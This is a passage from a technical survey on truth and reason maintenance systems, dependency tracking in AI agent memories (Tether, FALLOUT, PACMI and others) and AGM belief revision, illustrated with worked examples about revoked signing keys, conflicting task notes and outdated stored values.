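*A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) explains how the system stores this. Each belief is a node, which is "in" if it has at least one valid justification and "out" if it has none. A claim and its opposite can both be out if neither has a valid justification, so "out" doesn't mean false.

The usual kind of justification has two lists of other nodes, an in list and an out list. It is valid if every node on the in list is in and every node on the out list is out. This covers three cases:

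- If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid, and the node is a premise.
- If only the out list is empty, the node is an ordinary conclusion from the nodes on the in list.
- If the out list has something on it, the node is an assumption, which holds only as long as nobody finds a reason against it.

Support also can't be circular. Suppose a memory file cites the plan as its source for a retry limit, and the plan cites the memory file. Neither justification counts, so both nodes are out unless one has support from elsewhere.

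### Revoking K1, step by step

The table shows what an agent would need to store about the release script. V stands for N5 as a later session will read it, and R stands for N6 before anyone has written it.

| Node | Claim | In list | Out list |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | The release script has a correct signature from K1 | (empty) | (empty) |
| R | Someone has revoked K1 | No justification yet | No justification yet |
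| K | K1 is valid | (empty) | R |
| V | The release script passes verification | S, K | (empty) |

S is a premise, so it is in. R has no justification, so it is out. K is an assumption that holds as long as R is out, so K is in, and therefore V is in too.

Now an agent writes N6, which gives R a justification with two empty lists:

1. R goes in.
2. K's only justification requires R to be out, so K goes out.
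3. V's only justification requires K to be in, so V goes out.
4. S doesn't depend on K, so it stays in.

The program would then continue to anything that rests on V, such as a plan to release the script on Friday.

V is now unsettled. If the records also had a node for "the release script fails verification", that node would be out too, because nothing justifies it. This is the right result, since the team may only need to sign the script again. If someone signs it with a valid key K2, V gets a second justification and goes back in. If the script had carried both signatures from the start, V would have stayed in.

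### Tracing a contradiction back to its assumptions

Revoking a key is a simple case because everyone knows what has changed. Sometimes the reasoning program finds that several beliefs can't all be true but hasn't identified which to drop. It then marks a node as a contradiction and gives it a justification that lists those beliefs. When that node goes in, Doyle's system starts a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking.

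Suppose the made-up project's records contain these four claims:

- Retries stop after three attempts (N8, stored as a premise).
- No restart may lose a job (a premise).
- A1: Attempts are ten seconds apart (an assumption, unless a note gives a different interval).
- A2: The payment server takes a minute to restart (an assumption, unless a note gives a different time).

A job that starts just as the server goes down makes all three attempts in the first 20 seconds and is lost, which the second claim forbids. The reasoning program reports the contradiction, and the system does the following:

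1. It traces the justifications back from the contradiction and collects the assumptions, A1 and A2. It skips the premises.
2. It creates a new node, called a nogood, which records that A1 and A2 can't hold together.
3. It gives "the interval is different" a new justification, which is valid if the nogood and A2 are in. It does the same for "the restart time is different" with the nogood and A1.
4. One of these two nodes goes in. If it is the interval, A1 goes out. The contradiction then loses its support and goes out too.

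A2 stays in because the justification against it requires A1 to be in. The system keeps the nogood after the contradiction is gone, so it won't combine the same two assumptions again. A simpler program would undo its most recent assumption, even if that assumption had nothing to do with the contradiction.

But the actual mistake is N8, since the client never set a limit of three attempts. The procedure can't find it, because it treats premises and the conclusions that follow from them as correct and looks only for bad assumptions. It would give up a correct interval or a correct restart time to keep the invented limit. It also has no evidence for choosing between A1 and A2. The next section covers theories of which belief to give up.

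### Why Doyle changed the name

Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, defines the system mathematically, without reference to what the nodes mean. The user designates each node as ordinary or as a contradiction, and the system avoids any state that includes a contradiction node. It treats ordinary nodes as distinct from one another but gives them no other meaning.

Suppose an agent stores N3 ("Task 14 is done") and N4 ("Task 14 is in progress") as premises. Both are in, and the system doesn't detect the conflict because it doesn't read the notes' text. To make it react, someone has to create a third node, give it a justification with N3 and N4 on the in list, and mark it as a contradiction. One of the checkers from earlier sections could do this. Even then, the system couldn't remove the contradiction, because both notes are premises and backtracking stops if it finds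 no assumptions beneath the contradiction.

Doyle complains that some people misunderstand the system, which doesn't maintain consistency "in any important sense". It ensures only that the beliefs fit the justifications. Several sets of beliefs may fit, or none. For example, the rules "use Redis unless we use Postgres" and "use Postgres unless we use Redis" allow either database, so the system has to choose one.

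For these reasons Doyle preferred "reason maintenance", which he called "a less deceptive name" than "truth maintenance". Such a system passes on the consequences of contradictions that somebody reports to it. It doesn't find contradictions by reading, and it doesn't test whether a premise is true, so N8 would stay in unless somebody withdrew it.

### Keeping several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time. If two assumptions contradict each other, it works with one and drops the other, though much may follow from each separately. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a version of the truth maintenance system (TMS) that keeps both. It records the assumptions under which each node holds, instead of marking the node in or out.

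An environment is a set of assumptions. A node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. The node's label lists the smallest consistent environments in which it holds. Larger ones are redundant, because a node that holds under A and B also holds under A, B and C. A nogood here is an environment that leads to a contradiction. The system removes each nogood from all labels, along with every environment that contains it.

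In de Kleer's example, the reasoning program derives *y* = 0 from *x* + *y* = 1 and *x* = 1. The first equation has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and the second has {A, C}, {D, E}. The system has already recorded {A, B, E} as a nogood. To find the label of *y* = 0, it combines each environment of the first equation with each environment of the second.

| From *x* + *y* = 1 | From *x* = 1 | Combined | Does it go into the label? |
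|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | Yes |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | No, because it contains the nogood |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | No, because {A, B, C} already covers it |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | Yes |

If the release script had signatures from both K1 and K2, the label of N5 would be {K1 is valid}, {K2 is valid}. Revoking K1 would make the first environment a nogood, but N5 would still hold in the second. If the script had only K1's signature, revoking K1 would leave the label empty, which corresponds to "out" in Doyle's system.

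This design suits records that disagree. If N3 depends on the status note being right and N4 depends on the plan being right, those two assumptions together form a nogood, but an agent can still use everything that follows from either one alone.

The drawback is that labels can become very large, because *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ environments. If a claim rests on 20 others, and each of those has two alternative assumptions that would support it, the claim's label has 2²⁰ environments, over a million. De Kleer reports that the system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the smallest environments and most contradictions show up in small sets. The worst case arises only if someone does about 2ⁿ work setting up the problem or chooses a problem with 2ⁿ solutions.

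De Kleer's system doesn't examine what the claims say either. In both designs, the reasoning program supplies the justifications, which is easy because it has just applied a rule to particular beliefs and can list them. An agent that writes "the release script passed verification" has no such list unless something makes it write one.

### Tether

Tether, a memory for agents, requires that list. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, designed it for agents that publish things such as software packages and datasets. The agent must check that an object passes verification before publishing it. Checks take time or money, so it helps if the agent can rely on its notes about earlier ones.

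An object may rest on others. A library may use a model, for example, and the model may have a signature from a key. Whether an object *v* passes depends on all of them:

pass(*v*) = own(*v*) and pass(*u*₁) and … and pass(*u*ₖ)

Here own(*v*) is true if nothing is wrong with *v* itself, and *u*₁ to *u*ₖ are the objects that *v* rests on directly. If someone revokes the key, the model and the library both fail, but only the key appears in the revocation notice.

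Wang and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why ordinary notes can't deal with this. Two collections of notes are identical, except that one contains a note about the revocation. An agent that has to publish the library sees only the notes that a search retrieves, about ten of them. If none of these is about the key, the agent sees the same text in both cases and makes the same decision. Whether it publishes the library or holds it back, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Even an agent with a more capable model could be right in both only by running the check again, which is the work that the notes should have saved.

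The links are easy to see when the agent runs the check, though, because the build log that names the model and the key is often in the same conversation. Tether therefore has the language model that writes the notes add a "derived_from" field to each verdict, listing the exact versions that the verdict rests on.

When the agent later reads its notes, an ordinary program follows these links through the whole collection. If anything a passing verdict depends on has failed, is unsettled or has a newer version, the program shows the verdict as "null" instead of "true". The agent never sees the links, so it doesn't have to follow them.

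For N5, the agent would store "true" for the release script, with K1 in the "derived_from" field. After N6, K1 is recorded as failing, so the next session reads "null" for the script and runs the verification again. If the verification program doesn't look up revoked keys, the script will pass. Because this new verdict still rests on K1, Tether would show it as "null" to later sessions too, but the session that reran the verification may already have released the script.

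### The FALLOUT test

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on FALLOUT, a program that generates long simulated work histories. A language model plays the user, who pastes build logs, asks for checks and sometimes passes on a failure notice. Each notice comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it affects and names only the object that failed. The main test has 60 histories, with 720 requests to publish 2,903 objects in total. All the memories compared use the same histories.

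In the table, "plain notes" are Tether's notes without the links. A-Mem, Graphiti and Mem0 are existing memory systems for agents. The middle columns give the share of failing objects that the agent published anyway.

| Memory | The object itself had failed | Something it rests on had failed | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 0% | 4.05 |
| Plain notes | 1.2% | 61.9% | 1.08 |
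| Mem0 | 16.7% | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 8.9% | 3.45 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.3% | 2.54 |

With Tether, the agent published 4 of the 1,364 objects that failed because of something they depended on, while with plain notes it published 844. With Tether, it also ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verifies everything. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe, largely because the agent rechecked most objects.

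The results for plain notes fit the thought experiment. The agent judged 657 objects from its notes alone without having seen anything about the failure, and it published 645 of them. Showing the whole collection of notes to both the model that writes them and the agent that reads them helped, but the agent still published 25% of the objects that failed because of something else.

A team could also skip the links and discard every verdict whenever anything fails. Wang and colleagues found that this was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. Failures come late in these histories, so a real project with weekly failures would lose its verdicts much more often.

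Tether's rule about newer versions also wrongly withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, because an old version can keep working after a new one comes out. Rerunning the check helps only until the agent next reads the note, when the newer version is still on record and the rule applies again.

### How links get lost

The language model captured 99.8% of the links in the main test, where the user states what an object rests on in the same message that asks for the check. Wang and colleagues then ran a smaller test of 20 histories, in which some of these statements came in a different session from the check.

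| When the user states what the object rests on | Links captured | Published although something underneath had failed |
|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Plain notes did far worse at every timing, with 58% to 63%. But almost all of Tether's errors came from missing links. The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

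If the statement came first, the model could record the link only if a search returned the statement while the model was writing the verdict. It recorded all 274 links for which this happened and none of the other 52. If the statement came later, the model had to change a verdict already in the collection. It did so for 162 of the 236 links whose verdict it could see and for none of the 21 whose verdict it couldn't. The model's instructions were to update a note when the note's standing changed, and a new fact about what an object rests on doesn't change whether the object passed.

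Project records are more like this second test, because an agent may learn in March which key signed a script that another agent verified in January. A-Mem and Graphiti stayed at 2% to 3% in all three rows because the agent rechecked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that if links may be missing, an agent that must not publish any failing object should verify everything.

Errors can occur because a link is missing or because the model never recorded the failure. All the results above come from GPT-6 Luna. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the notes and acted on them, the agent with Tether published 30% of the objects that failed because of something else, compared with 78% with plain notes. Of the 411 errors with Tether, 210 involved a missing link and 201 a failure that the model hadn't written down. The model was most likely to miss failures that the user mentioned in passing while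 asking for something else.

Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for software written in the programming language Go. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check of the affected versions, the agent with Tether published none of the software that depended on those versions, while the agent with plain notes published 62%. When the user only mentioned the advisory, the model usually left the affected versions marked as passing. The agent with Tether still published none of the dependent software, but only because the fixed versions were on record and triggered the rule about newer versions. Without that rule, it published 54%.

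### Who or what supplies the links in other systems

Several other systems from 2026 follow dependencies between an agent's notes. Some start from links that somebody else has provided. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as Tether, places its system in the tradition of truth maintenance. When new evidence arrives, a language model decides which notes the evidence replaces. A program then follows the links and gives each dependent note one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. It never deletes the text, because answering a question about the past may require it.

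The people who built PACMI's test also supplied the links between notes. Each of the 100 cases has six notes, and three of them form a chain in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. The correct states follow mechanically from the chain, so PACMI's perfect score shows only that the program works as designed.

The agent's accuracy in answering questions is the more informative measure. With PACMI it made 3 errors in 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of this gain came from a separate step that checks whether the question assumes something outdated. Without following the links, the agent made 11 errors, which isn't significantly different from 3 (p = 0.057). With only six notes, the agent could usually read the new evidence next to the old notes and notice the problem without the links.

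The stricter system in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws everything derived from a faulty source at once, and restores each item only after rebuilding and validating it. None of the faulty material stays in use, compared with 70% to 94% under six existing memory systems. But the design itself guarantees this zero, and only if the system has a complete record of what each item was derived from. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) similarly reports that its method finds every affected claim when it has the correct dependencies.

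Other systems use a language model to infer the links from past conversations. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which again has the same first author as Tether, describes one called StateGraph. It first collects pairs of claims that might be connected, such as claims about the same task or with words like "because". It then asks the model whether the second claim would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. This separates pairs in which the second claim depends on the first from pairs that are merely about the same thing. Before withdrawing a claim, StateGraph also checks whether anything else supports it.

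Leaving out that question raised the rate at which StateGraph wrongly withdrew claims from 5.2% to 19.0%. The test had only 50 cases, all written by the researchers. The same model proposes the links, tests them and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents that rejoin a team after an absence. If one item is recorded as replacing or revoking another, the method applies the change directly. For other changes, a language model looks for events that might have undermined a note, then judges each pair of event and note. This approach gave no consistent benefit on a test where the replacements were explicit. On a test where they were only implied, its accuracy with a Qwen model was 52%, compared with 30% for the best of the simpler methods.

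A third source of links is the list of records the agent read. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, had agents draw up plans of about 15 decisions each, on matters such as choosing suppliers and scheduling jobs. A language model then read each plan and the records the agent had opened, and listed the fields each decision depended on. When a field changed, a program selected only the decisions that depended on it, about six on average, and the model redid those.

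| How the agent updated its plan | Correct plans, GPT-6 Luna | Correct plans, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reworked every decision from all the records | 99.4% | 100% |
| Followed the extracted links | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| Followed the correct links | 98.0% | 100% |

Both models did almost perfectly with the correct links, so the errors came mainly from the extracted ones. An agent that opens the record for supplier A and finds it suitable has no reason to open B and C. If A later becomes unsuitable, the links don't lead to B or C, because nothing records that they were alternatives. GPT-6.1 Sol opened fewer of the relevant records and lost more links. In a separate test on 30 workflows, Retinraj deleted about 30% of the links, and neither model produced a correct plan after an update.

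Giving the model a list of all the records, without their contents, brought Sol to 100% on 60 new workflows but Luna to only 85%. Even with Sol, the total cost was only 4% lower than for reworking the whole plan, because extracting the links also costs money. *MemShift* (2026) makes the related point that, for notes derived from personal data, what an agent read only approximates what its notes depend on.

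The next table compares how many of the true links each system captured. The tests differ, so the figures are only a rough comparison.

| System | Who or what supplies the links | Share of true links captured |
|---|---|---|
| PACMI | The people who built the test | All, by design |
| Tether | A language model, as it records the verdict | 99.8% in the main test |
| Retinraj's prototype | A language model, from the records the agent read | 94.9% (Luna), 82.4% (Sol) |
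| StateGraph | A language model, from past conversations | At most 62.5% |

Losing a few links matters more when chains are long. If a system captures each link with 90% probability, independently of the others, it captures a complete chain of three links only 73% of the time.

### Changed sources and false claims

Even a complete set of links shows only which notes to reconsider. *Change-Provenant Supervision* (2026) measured this using six amendments to policy documents and 80 stored outputs based on those documents. Following the links from the amended clauses raised 56 alarms, 40 of them for outputs that needed new content. The other 16 were for outputs that rested on an amended clause but were still acceptable. Flagging every output based on an amended document found the same 40 but raised 120 alarms.

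A language model can sort these alarms if it is asked whether a specific claim still holds. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) tested this with claims of the form "this test passes", which can be checked by running the test after a code change. When Anand asked five models whether each change preserved the software's behaviour, they objected to 59% to 72% of the changes, but only 29% to 33% of their alarms were right, compared with 25% for flagging claims at random. When Anand asked the same models whether one particular claim still held, 71% to 97% of their alarms were right. A team could therefore use links to find the notes that a change might affect, then have a model judge each one.

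Sometimes an agent lacks the evidence to judge whether a claim still holds. *EA-Graph* (2026), a system for coding agents, links each claim to the exact content that the agent used to verify it, and classifies the claim as unaffected, affected or unprovable. A claim is unprovable if something it rests on has changed and the agent can't see the new content. An agent that reads N5 after the revocation is in a similar position until it reruns the verification.

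### The eight notes

If the only link is from N5 to K1, a program raises one alarm on the eight notes, about N5. The alarm is correct, so precision is 100%, but recall is 20%. The earlier checks missed N5, unless the verification program happened to look up revoked keys.

Linking N1 and N2 to the files they depend on would raise recall to 60%, but harmless edits would trigger the same needless alarms as under the freshness rule. N3 would need a link to the version of the code that the agent tested, and every later commit would then put N3 in doubt.

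A link would also be useful for N7, even though N7 is true. The choice of Postgres rests on the load test in which Redis lost messages. If someone later finds that the test used the wrong settings, the link will flag the decision for review, even if the new note mentions neither the queue nor Postgres.

N8 stays in whether an agent stored it as a premise or gave "the client" as its source, because the client never made the statement and so nobody will withdraw it.

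## Deciding which of two conflicting notes to keep

A checker can detect that N3 and N4 contradict each other, but someone still has to decide which note later sessions should read. The backtracking procedure in the previous section can't help, because both notes are premises. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of choice, called belief revision, since the 1970s. Their theory separates what logic can settle from what someone has to decide on other grounds.

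### Adding, removing and replacing claims

The standard theory is the AGM model, which carries the initials of the three people who developed it. In 1985, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, set out conditions that any rational change of beliefs should meet. The theory works with a belief set K, which contains some claims and everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three ways to change it:

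- Expansion, K + p, adds a claim p and whatever follows from K and p together. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other claims that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the set consistent.

Contraction is different from denial. An agent that removes "task 14 is done" from the records reopens the question of whether the task is done, while an agent that writes "task 14 is not done" answers it.

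The Levi identity, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed, builds revision out of the other two operations (¬p means "not p"):

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To record p, an agent first removes the claim that p is false and anything that would imply that claim, and then adds p.

The theory has six basic and two supplementary postulates for revision. In the table, Cn(A) is everything that follows from the claims in A.

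| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The result contains the new claim |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict K, nothing has to go |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The result contradicts itself only if the new claim does |
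| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new claim makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p and q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by both claims at once gives nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p and q) | If q fits with the result of revising by p, the two routes lead to the same place |

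### Task 14 and the failing test

Suppose the records contain two claims about task 14:

- D: Task 14 is done.
- D → T: If task 14 is done, its tests pass.

Two claims in an agent's notes together imply a third, T, that the tests pass. A new session runs the tests and one fails, so the agent has to revise its notes by ¬T. By the Levi identity, it must first contract them by T, so that they no longer imply T, and then add ¬T. Deleting T alone isn't enough, because the other two claims still imply it, so the agent must also delete at least one of them.

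| What the agent keeps | What the records imply afterwards |
|---|---|
| The rule that done tasks pass their tests | Task 14 is not done |
| "Task 14 is done" | Task 14 is an exception to the rule |
| Neither | Task 14 may or may not be done |

All three results are compatible with all eight postulates, so logic alone doesn't determine which one is right. In the made-up project, keeping the rule gives the right answer because task 14 is still in progress. But if a team marks tasks as done when it merges them and repairs unreliable tests later, dropping the rule would be the right way to resolve the same three claims.

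### Entrenchment

To choose, the agent needs an extra ordering of its beliefs. Gärdenfors called it epistemic entrenchment. Here p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, so the agent should give up p more readily. When an agent contracts by p, it keeps another belief q only if:

p < (p or q)

In the example, the agent contracts by T. It keeps D if T < (T or D). It keeps the rule if T < (D → T), because "T or the rule" is equivalent to the rule. Together, "T or D" and "D → T" imply T. Under the theory, at least one part of a combined claim must rank no higher than the whole, so at least one of the two conditions fails and the agent can never keep both D and the rule. The ordering determines which of the three results in the table it gets.

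Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how much they explain, so that a general law outranks a single fact. Following that ranking would mean keeping the rule about done tasks and dropping D, which is correct here. But a project's rules are often goals that people break, so they shouldn't always outrank a single fact.

The theory doesn't supply the ordering, and *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that it gives little guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. Shapiro found two pieces of advice in the AGM literature, to lose as little information as possible and to give up the least important beliefs. The first doesn't help with task 14, since dropping either D or the rule removes the conflict. For the second, one system that Shapiro describes let users rank individual claims. Another researcher sorted the claims into categories and ranked those, which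 Shapiro thought much easier. A project could likewise rank its kinds of record, for example by putting test results above status notes.

### When the newest claim is the mistaken one

The success postulate requires the agent to accept every new claim. That is a poor rule for project records, because an agent can write "task 14 is done" without having run the tests, and the note it replaces may have been right.

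Theories of non-prioritised revision drop this requirement. In semi-revision, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts. In Makinson's screened revision, the agent rejects any claim that conflicts with its core beliefs. In selective revision, the agent can accept only part of a claim. For example, if a new note reads "task 14 is merged and done" but a test still fails, the agent could accept that the task is merged but not that it is done.

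These methods solve the problem only if the agent knows which claims to protect. If someone filed N8 under the client's core requirements, screened revision would reject the client's own correction.

### Writing down only what someone claimed

Another objection is that a belief set is infinite, so no file can hold it. "Task 14 is done" implies "task 14 is done or Redis is down", and any other statement could replace "Redis is down". Levi replied that the set represents what someone is committed to believing, which is more than they actually have in mind.

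A practical alternative is the belief base, a finite set of claims that each stand on their own. A claim that only follows from others is dropped when the claims supporting it are removed. A folder of notes is much closer to a belief base than to a belief set. Even so, Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is intractable in the worst case, so a program may have to approximate it.

With a base, the way an agent wrote its notes affects what happens later. Take two versions of the records:

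- One contains "task 14 is done" and "its tests pass".
- The other contains "task 14 is done" and "if task 14 is done, its tests pass".

Both versions have the same consequences. When a test fails, though, the agent can repair the first version by deleting "its tests pass", which leaves "task 14 is done". In the second version, it has to give up either the task's state or the rule. N3 is in the first form, so an agent that corrects only the sentence about the tests would leave the false claim that the task is done.

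Bases also avoid a problem with recovery, an AGM postulate for contraction. Recovery requires that removing a claim and then adding it back restores everything that was there before. Suppose an agent has noted that a client wants exports to PDF and to Excel, and then learns that its source was a call with a different client. It drops both claims, along with the weaker claim that the client wants PDF or Excel. A week later, the client says they want one of the two but haven't decided which. Under recovery, both original claims would return. With a base that held them separately, only the weaker claim returns.

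A base can also be inconsistent for a while without losing information. The agent can write the new claim first and then remove the old one it contradicts, which is how most notes change in practice. A closed set would lose the information, because a contradiction implies every claim and so all inconsistent closed sets are identical.

### Notes that were wrong and notes that have expired

Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that the AGM postulates suit revision, which takes in new information about a world that hasn't changed. They don't suit update, which brings the records up to date after the world has changed.

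*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) illustrates the difference with lights in two rooms, but the example also works with servers. An agent knows that the test server and the live server run the same version, either 2.3 or 2.4. It then learns that the live server runs 2.4.

- If nobody has installed anything since, the test server must run 2.4 too. This is revision.
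- If someone has just installed 2.4 on the live server, the test server may still run 2.3. This is update.

The new fact is the same in both cases, but the agent should draw different conclusions because update satisfies only a weaker version of the vacuity postulate. Under the full postulate, the agent would keep all its records, including the claim that the servers match, since the new fact doesn't contradict them. Bonanno argues that revision and update are otherwise closer than people suppose, since six of the eight postulates hold for both.

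N1 is an example of an update. The command "make test" was right until someone renamed it, so an old log entry recording that it succeeded is still true. The agent needs only the new command and the date of the change.

N3 is a case of revision if the test was already failing when the agent wrote the note. Anything that later sessions concluded from N3 is then suspect, including statements about the past such as "version 2.4 went out with all tests passing". The agent's other notes from that session are also worth rechecking. If a later commit broke the test, N3 has expired in the same way as N1. The test fails today in either case, but a program can tell which one applies by running the tests on the version of the code that existed when the agent wrote the note.

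Many memories don't distinguish entries that were wrong from entries that are outdated. *Knowing the Store* (2026) examined one store in which 31 entries were marked as retracted, meaning that they had been wrong. Of these, 16 also had the pointer that the store uses for outdated entries, so its metadata couldn't separate the two kinds.

### Letting the newest note win

Agent memories mostly use simpler rules. With "last write wins", a new value overwrites the old one. In the theory's terms, this is revision with a fixed ordering that always ranks an older claim on the same question lower. A memory that compares timestamps keeps both notes and uses the later one when an agent reads them.

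Some memory systems require more than a later date before they replace a note. In *DuplexLedger* (2026), a new item replaces an old one only if it concerns the same thing, comes later, and a program has classified it as an update with enough confidence. A passing remark about an old retry limit therefore can't overwrite the current one.

MemStrata, a memory for coding assistants, looks for notes with the same subject and relation. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, describes how it handles a new statement:

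1. It extracts a subject, a relation and a value, such as (service, port, 8080).
2. It looks for a current entry with the same subject and relation.
3. If the value is the same, the new statement is a duplicate.
4. If the value differs, the program records an end date for the old entry, links it to its replacement, and marks the new one as current.

Searches return only current entries, but the old ones stay on file. No language model decides whether two entries conflict.

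Yadav chose this rule because embedding similarity didn't distinguish contradictions from duplicates. In 98 labelled pairs of statements, the average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for duplicates. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Even the best similarity threshold for detecting duplicates was right only two times out of three.

The key a system uses to match notes determines which ones it treats as conflicting. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested a rule that matched memories by address alone. On a collection with several memories about each subject, the rule wrongly retired 47% of the memories. For example, "The queue uses Postgres" and "the queue holds 500 jobs" share a subject but don't conflict. Adding the relation to the key helps only if the categories are fine enough. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system filed a permanent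 allergy under a person's state of health, and a note about a passing cold then replaced it. The memory design in *STALE* also records how many values each slot can hold, so that a project can have several maintainers but only one latest release.

Agents can also record which note replaces another. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a log for coding agents in which a new decision can name the one it replaces. The program then hides the old decision from the summary that agents read but keeps it in the log. It never infers replacements from the text. This avoids false matches, but if an agent reverses a decision without naming the old one, both remain in force.

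### Recognising that two notes concern the same fact

Each automatic rule above depends on matching the new note with the right old one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how hard that is, using 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. The statements were added to the memory in chronological order, followed by a question about the current value. A plain similarity search returned an outdated value first for 53% of the questions.

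Murshed then tried several ways to recognise statements about the same fact, so that the memory could overwrite the old value. In one condition, every statement used the person's or organisation's full name. In the other, later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. The table shows how often the current value came up first for the 468 test facts.

| How the memory recognises the same fact | Full names | Short forms |
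|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| The exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Approximate spelling, compared with a list of full names | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| A list that also contains the short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Approximate spelling, applied to the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| Perfect recognition (from the answer key) | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Exact matching was almost perfect only when the names didn't vary. Even perfect name recognition fell short of 100%, because the memory still used similarity to match the question with a stored statement. Applying the name matcher to the question too fixed this without extra overhead, though the task was easier because the questions always used full names.

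Project notes have the same difficulty, and a project's shared list of component names would serve the same purpose as the list in the table. The test sentences came from templates, so free prose would probably be harder.

### What each repair costs

Finding the current value first doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. Murshed gave two language models the five statements that each method returned and asked them the same questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

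| Repair | Statements stored | Current value came first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 995 | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Put the newest result first | 995 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwrite, matching by similarity | 513 | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite, matching by full name | 467 | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Sorting by date doubled the share of searches in which the current value came first, but without dates Qwen's answers got worse. The old value was still in the text it read. With the other model, GLM-4.6, sorting improved the answers from 61.1% to 67.7%. Sorting also improved Qwen's answers when the order of the statements was reversed, so the benefit depended on how the program presented the results.

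Showing the dates is the simplest fix, and it brought both models to about 95%. The dates have to reflect when each fact was true, which a file's modification time doesn't. Overwriting works without dates, but only if statements arrive in the right order, and it destroys the old value. If two different facts were treated as one, nobody can undo the merge.

Marking old values as replaced keeps them recoverable, as long as later searches take the mark into account. Even then, showing an agent the history can lead to mistakes. In *Ground Truth First*, a memory system that mentioned the previous value in a sentence answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, while one that showed each version as a separate entry answered 72 correctly.

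### Real changes from GitHub

*Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026) tested MemStrata on changes to real software, taken from 707 GitHub bug reports and the code changes that fixed them. A language model looked for fixes that changed exactly one value, such as renaming a login function from authenticate_user to login. Of the 707 fixes, 130 (18.4%) qualified. Most of the others changed the program's logic or several values at once.

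Each change was written as two sentences that differed only in the value. The memory received the sentence with the old value first, and a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, then had to give the current value. In one version of the test, the model could decline to answer.

| Memory | Correct, could decline | Old value, could decline | Correct, had to answer | Old value, had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
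| Plain retrieval | 56.9% | 26.2% | 61.5% | 36.1% |
| Retrieval, with a language model reordering the results | 58.5% | 26.2% | 59.2% | 37.7% |
| MemStrata | 90.8% | 2.3% | 98.5% | 0% to 1.5% |

Reordering didn't help because both sentences were equally relevant to the question. During the study, Yadav also found that MemStrata ignored capitals and punctuation when it compared values, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a duplicate and kept the old path.

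This is a best case for MemStrata, which is Yadav's own product. The test included a fix only if MemStrata's extractor had given both sentences the same subject and relation, the step Murshed found hardest. The sentences also had no dates, and Murshed's results suggest dates would have closed much of the gap. The 36% to 38% is therefore how often a small model picks the old value when nothing in the text distinguishes it from the new one.

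### Ranking the sources

Under a fixed order of authority, an older note can take precedence over a newer one. For the made-up project, the order might be the client's own words, then the output of a test run, then the decision log, then agents' status notes. If an agent invents a retry limit after the client has asked for five attempts, the client's request takes precedence despite being older. This applies the ranking by category that Shapiro describes to files.

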